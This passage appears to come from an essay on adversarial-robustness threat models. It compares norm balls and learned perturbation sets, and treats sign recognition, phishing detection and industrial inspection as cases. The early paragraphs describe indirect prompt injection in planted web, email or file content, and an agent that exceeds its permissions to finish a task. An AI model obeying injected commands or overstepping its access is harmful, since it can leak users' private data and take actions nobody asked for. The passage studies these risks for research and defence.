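A somewhat different problem arises when an assistant reads web pages, emails or files containing instructions that an outsider wrote to redirect it. The US taxonomy gives this its own category, indirect prompt injection, which can disrupt a system, corrupt its output or expose private data. The danger grows when the assistant has tools for taking actions, such as sending email.

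Rando and colleagues regard these attackers as unbounded too. But the situation does retain some of the structure of a perturbation set. Let u be the user's request and c the material that the assistant reads. The attacker controls only some part of c, so one could define

S(u, c) = {(u, c′) : c′ agrees with c everywhere outside the attacker's part}.

These threat models limit what an attacker can access rather than how far the attacker can change an input. Sticker attacks are limited in a similar way, since the sticker may have any pattern but must stay on the sign. Whether an attack succeeded can also be a factual question, such as whether the assistant sent an email that the user had not asked for.

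The difficulty returns in deciding what should stay the same across the set. A classifier should keep its label, but an assistant that gave the same answer whatever a document contained would be useless. It has to use the facts in the attacker's part of the document while ignoring the commands there. This requirement is clear for an action that is never acceptable, such as sending a password to a stranger, but not for a summary or a recommendation, because a false fact can mislead the assistant as effectively as a command.

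Some failures involve no hostile input. An agent, meaning a language model that carries out long tasks with tools, could exceed its permissions simply because doing so helps it finish an ordinary task. No x′ causes this failure, and removing suspicious text from x would not prevent it. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an adversary from their taxonomy of attacks. Norm balls, Wasserstein balls and learned sets do not cover them either, because they describe only what may happen to an input, not what a system may do with its access.

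### What the convenient sets made possible

Work on norm balls is still useful. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists the threat from real attackers as only one of several reasons to study robustness. Another is that tiny changes, which people hardly notice, can reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to guessing. Robustness therefore measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses, even if real attackers never compute gradients.

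Convenient perturbation sets also helped researchers expose bad defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that ICLR had accepted that year. Some relied on a form of gradient masking, and attacks designed around this circumvented seven of the nine. In 2019, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter reported 76% accuracy against attacks within a Wasserstein ball. Because they had stated exactly which images the ball contained, others could search it better and find attacks that lowered this accuracy.

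Defences for language models are harder to refute conclusively. Rando and colleagues find that the original evaluations of several defences overestimated their strength, and that none comes with a formal account of what it withstands. They concede that newer models are harder to attack on average but see hardly any progress in the worst case.

Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that the problems may only look harder because researchers have stopped studying toy problems. The field could have defined small problems for text as well, such as attacks that may add only a prefix of fixed length or change a limited number of words, but it mostly preferred realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues accept both realistic attacks and narrowly defined problems, and ask researchers to state which one each paper studies. An attack on a real product is useful even if nobody can define "harmful"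 precisely, but a study meant to advance understanding should choose a problem narrow enough to measure.

This division is fair, but it limits what results on the narrow problems can show about the broad ones. Robustness to small norm-bounded changes remains a largely open problem after a decade, and Rando's team argue that a field unable to solve the narrow version has little hope of solving the broad one. But solving the narrow version would not necessarily solve the broad one. A norm-ball certificate would be just as valid for a car's detector as for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the car could still miss a sign with a sticker on it.

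### Where a learned set would fit

A learned perturbation set works best for changes that nobody chooses, such as weather and lighting, so it suits few of the attacks above. A fixed camera over a production line is perhaps the easiest case. Its owner can create training pairs by photographing the same part under every lamp setting, and an inspector can confirm that a scratch is still visible in each picture. Grosse and colleagues also found that many deployed models use data with far fewer features than the images used in research. An industrial sensor could provide pairs of such data by taking repeated readings of the same object.

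Sign recognition is a harder but more important case. Wang's team drove only on sunny afternoons, in light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux, but a real system also has to work at dusk and in fog. A learned perturbation set could help search the conditions between those a manufacturer has photographed, such as moderate fog with a low sun behind it.

Such a test should choose a single latent vector z for the car's whole approach and apply it to every view, giving the sequence g(z, x₁), …, g(z, x_T). Choosing a new z for each frame would let the fog change in whatever way harmed the detector most, which real fog doesn't do. The test should count a failure only if the car as a whole responds wrongly. A generator trained on single photographs might produce fog that flickers or doesn't vary with distance even when z is fixed, so it would need training on sequences.

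A manufacturer would still have to show that the generator provides a benefit beyond the photographs alone, since it did not improve ordinary accuracy in Wong and Kolter's lighting experiment. A company with photographs of nearly every condition could instead score its system on the worst of them.

The phishing study points to a more serious limit. Most of the detector's failures came from natural changes that its developers could not have predicted. A learned set contains variations on changes that someone has already collected, so it would have missed these, as would a norm ball.

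No well-known industrial or regulated product relies on a learned perturbation set. Regulation could create a use for one, since the EU's AI Act requires assessments of security and vulnerability, as Grosse and colleagues point out. An assessor could not check a learned set by reading a formula, so the company would have to freeze the generator and its radius, report how closely the set matches new pairs of photographs, and have people check whether the correct answer has changed in the most extreme images. A company that chose its own pairs could leave out the conditions in which its product fails, so it would be better for an independent laboratory to choose the pairs and train the generator.
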